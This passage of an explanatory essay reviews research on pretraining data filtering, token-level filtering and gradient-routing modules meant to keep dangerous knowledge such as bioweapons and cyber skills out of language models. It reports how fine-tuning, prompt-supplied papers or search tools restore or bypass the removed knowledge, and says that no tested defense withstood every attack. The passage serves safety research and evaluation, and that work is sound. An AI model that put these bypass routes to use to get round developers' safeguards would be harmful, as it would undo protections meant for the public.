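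The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered knowledge either. But 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data, and each run took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the research dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

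### Why information in the prompt still works

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply such a passage automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents this possibility as a general limit on anything developers do during training.

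The test somewhat overstates the weakness, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. Answering them shows that a model can find a sentence and repeat its content, which is much easier than combining many papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for an agent that can read thousands of papers and work out which ones matter.

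The team tried adding circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The combination made models much worse at using dangerous information in the prompt, but none of the defenses withstood every attack the team tried. A filtered model's ability to use such information can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and serve the same model to everyone else without the database.

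### What companies have achieved with their own filters

Anthropic published a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained pairs of models for comparison. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. Scores on general knowledge, programming and prose did not fall significantly.

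The unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment is only weak evidence about stronger models. The experiment also shows that it is hard to check a filter in advance. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on labeled examples needed too much compute to run on everything, so the team tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than unfiltered models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic examples they used to grade the classifiers differed too much from real web text. They left the question of how well their filtered models would resist fine-tuning to later work.

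In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite research that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. They can't say why, because companies often don't disclose how much they filtered. Some developers haven't yet aimed their filters at dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

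Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behavior. Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to push into toxic replies after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any text, because neither requires precise facts, while technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

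### Filtering single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens instead of whole documents, because a document about cheese, for example, may contain one useful sentence on mold. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In the stricter version, they replaced each medical token with a blank.

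With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Developers could still train the filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it learned to do so more reliably than the unfiltered model.

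Someone who fine-tunes only on medical text can restore the knowledge with far less computing than the factor of 7,000 suggests. In a test of this kind of fine-tuning, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had undergone unlearning. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and criteria for catching up, so the tenfold advantage for document filtering may not carry over to other fields.

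Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but those models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to learn what had been filtered out.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Every filter misses something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to cope with this by collecting the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model. Shilov and colleagues refined the method as follows:

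1. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labeled as that subject, only the reserved part changes.
3. On some of the text labeled as safe, they switch the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without it.
4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had read 965,000 of those tokens, less than 1%. If they had used filtering instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

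They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering, but only 50 after unlearning. The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6%. Their models had at most 254 million parameters, and they expect the method to share filtering's weakness when someone supplies the information in the prompt.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorized passages to a reserved part of the model. It found that the method made the model noticeably worse even before that part was deleted, and that deleting it did further damage. A field of knowledge may be easier to separate than scattered passages, but the result shows that the details of the method matter.

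Roland and colleagues have since built models of up to 5 billion parameters with a removable module for each of several fields, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With a module switched off, the model closely resembled one trained on filtered data. One training run can therefore replace five, and trusted users can have a version with the module they need. Their fine-tuning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that someone with more resources could recover some of the removed knowledge.

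Removable modules change who has the latent capability. A person who downloads the reduced model would have to train it on the field again, while the developer, or anyone who stole the complete weights, would only have to switch the module back on. The method could eventually also cover some of what models learn after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion parameters.

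### Which jumps this could prevent

Suppose a dangerous task requires both specialist facts and general reasoning. Let f be the chance that a model has the facts, and r the chance that it reasons correctly once it has them. The model then succeeds with probability f × r. Now suppose a new training method doubles r from 30% to 60%.

| | Chance of having the facts | Success before | Success after | Jump |
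|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 80% | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| Filtered model | 10% | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Filtered model with a search tool | 70% | 21% | 42% | 21 points |

Filtering makes the jump much smaller as long as the facts are hard to find. A developer who kept such facts out would be less exposed to an unexpected gain in reasoning, even without knowing when it would come. This is an advantage over a measured safety margin, which requires the developer to anticipate the size of the gain.

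Search removes most of that protection and creates a new way for the model's ability to jump unexpectedly. Giving the improved filtered model a search tool raises its success from 6% to 42%, a bigger jump than the new training method caused in the unfiltered model. If elicitation includes search, filtering has lowered what the model shows much more than what it can do, widening the gap. Evaluators should therefore test a filtered model with the best tools and documents a user could give it.

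Filtering is also less promising when the dangerous skill is an application of a general one. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem because attack and defense are so closely connected. Switching off the cybersecurity module in Roland and colleagues' model made it worse at predicting cybersecurity research papers, but finding flaws in software also depends on programming, which stayed in the rest of the network. The recent jumps mostly involved skills that draw on general ones. Reasoning models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's mathematical results all depended on mathematics, programming or persistence over long tasks. No developer would filter those out, and leaving out virology would hardly have changed any of these jumps.

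Models may also infer what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments quoted in English web pages. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether unsafe abilities could emerge from data that passed a filter. They also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. The experiments here stop at 6.9 billion parameters, so these questions remain open for the largest models.

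A developer has to choose which field to filter out before pretraining starts. If the choice or the filter is wrong, the developer may find out only after a long training run, and would then have to pretrain again or fall back on unlearning. Filtering therefore suits dangers that people can already name, such as biological weapons. It offers little protection against the abilities Pachocki expects to appear at a lower loss, because he doesn't know what they will be.
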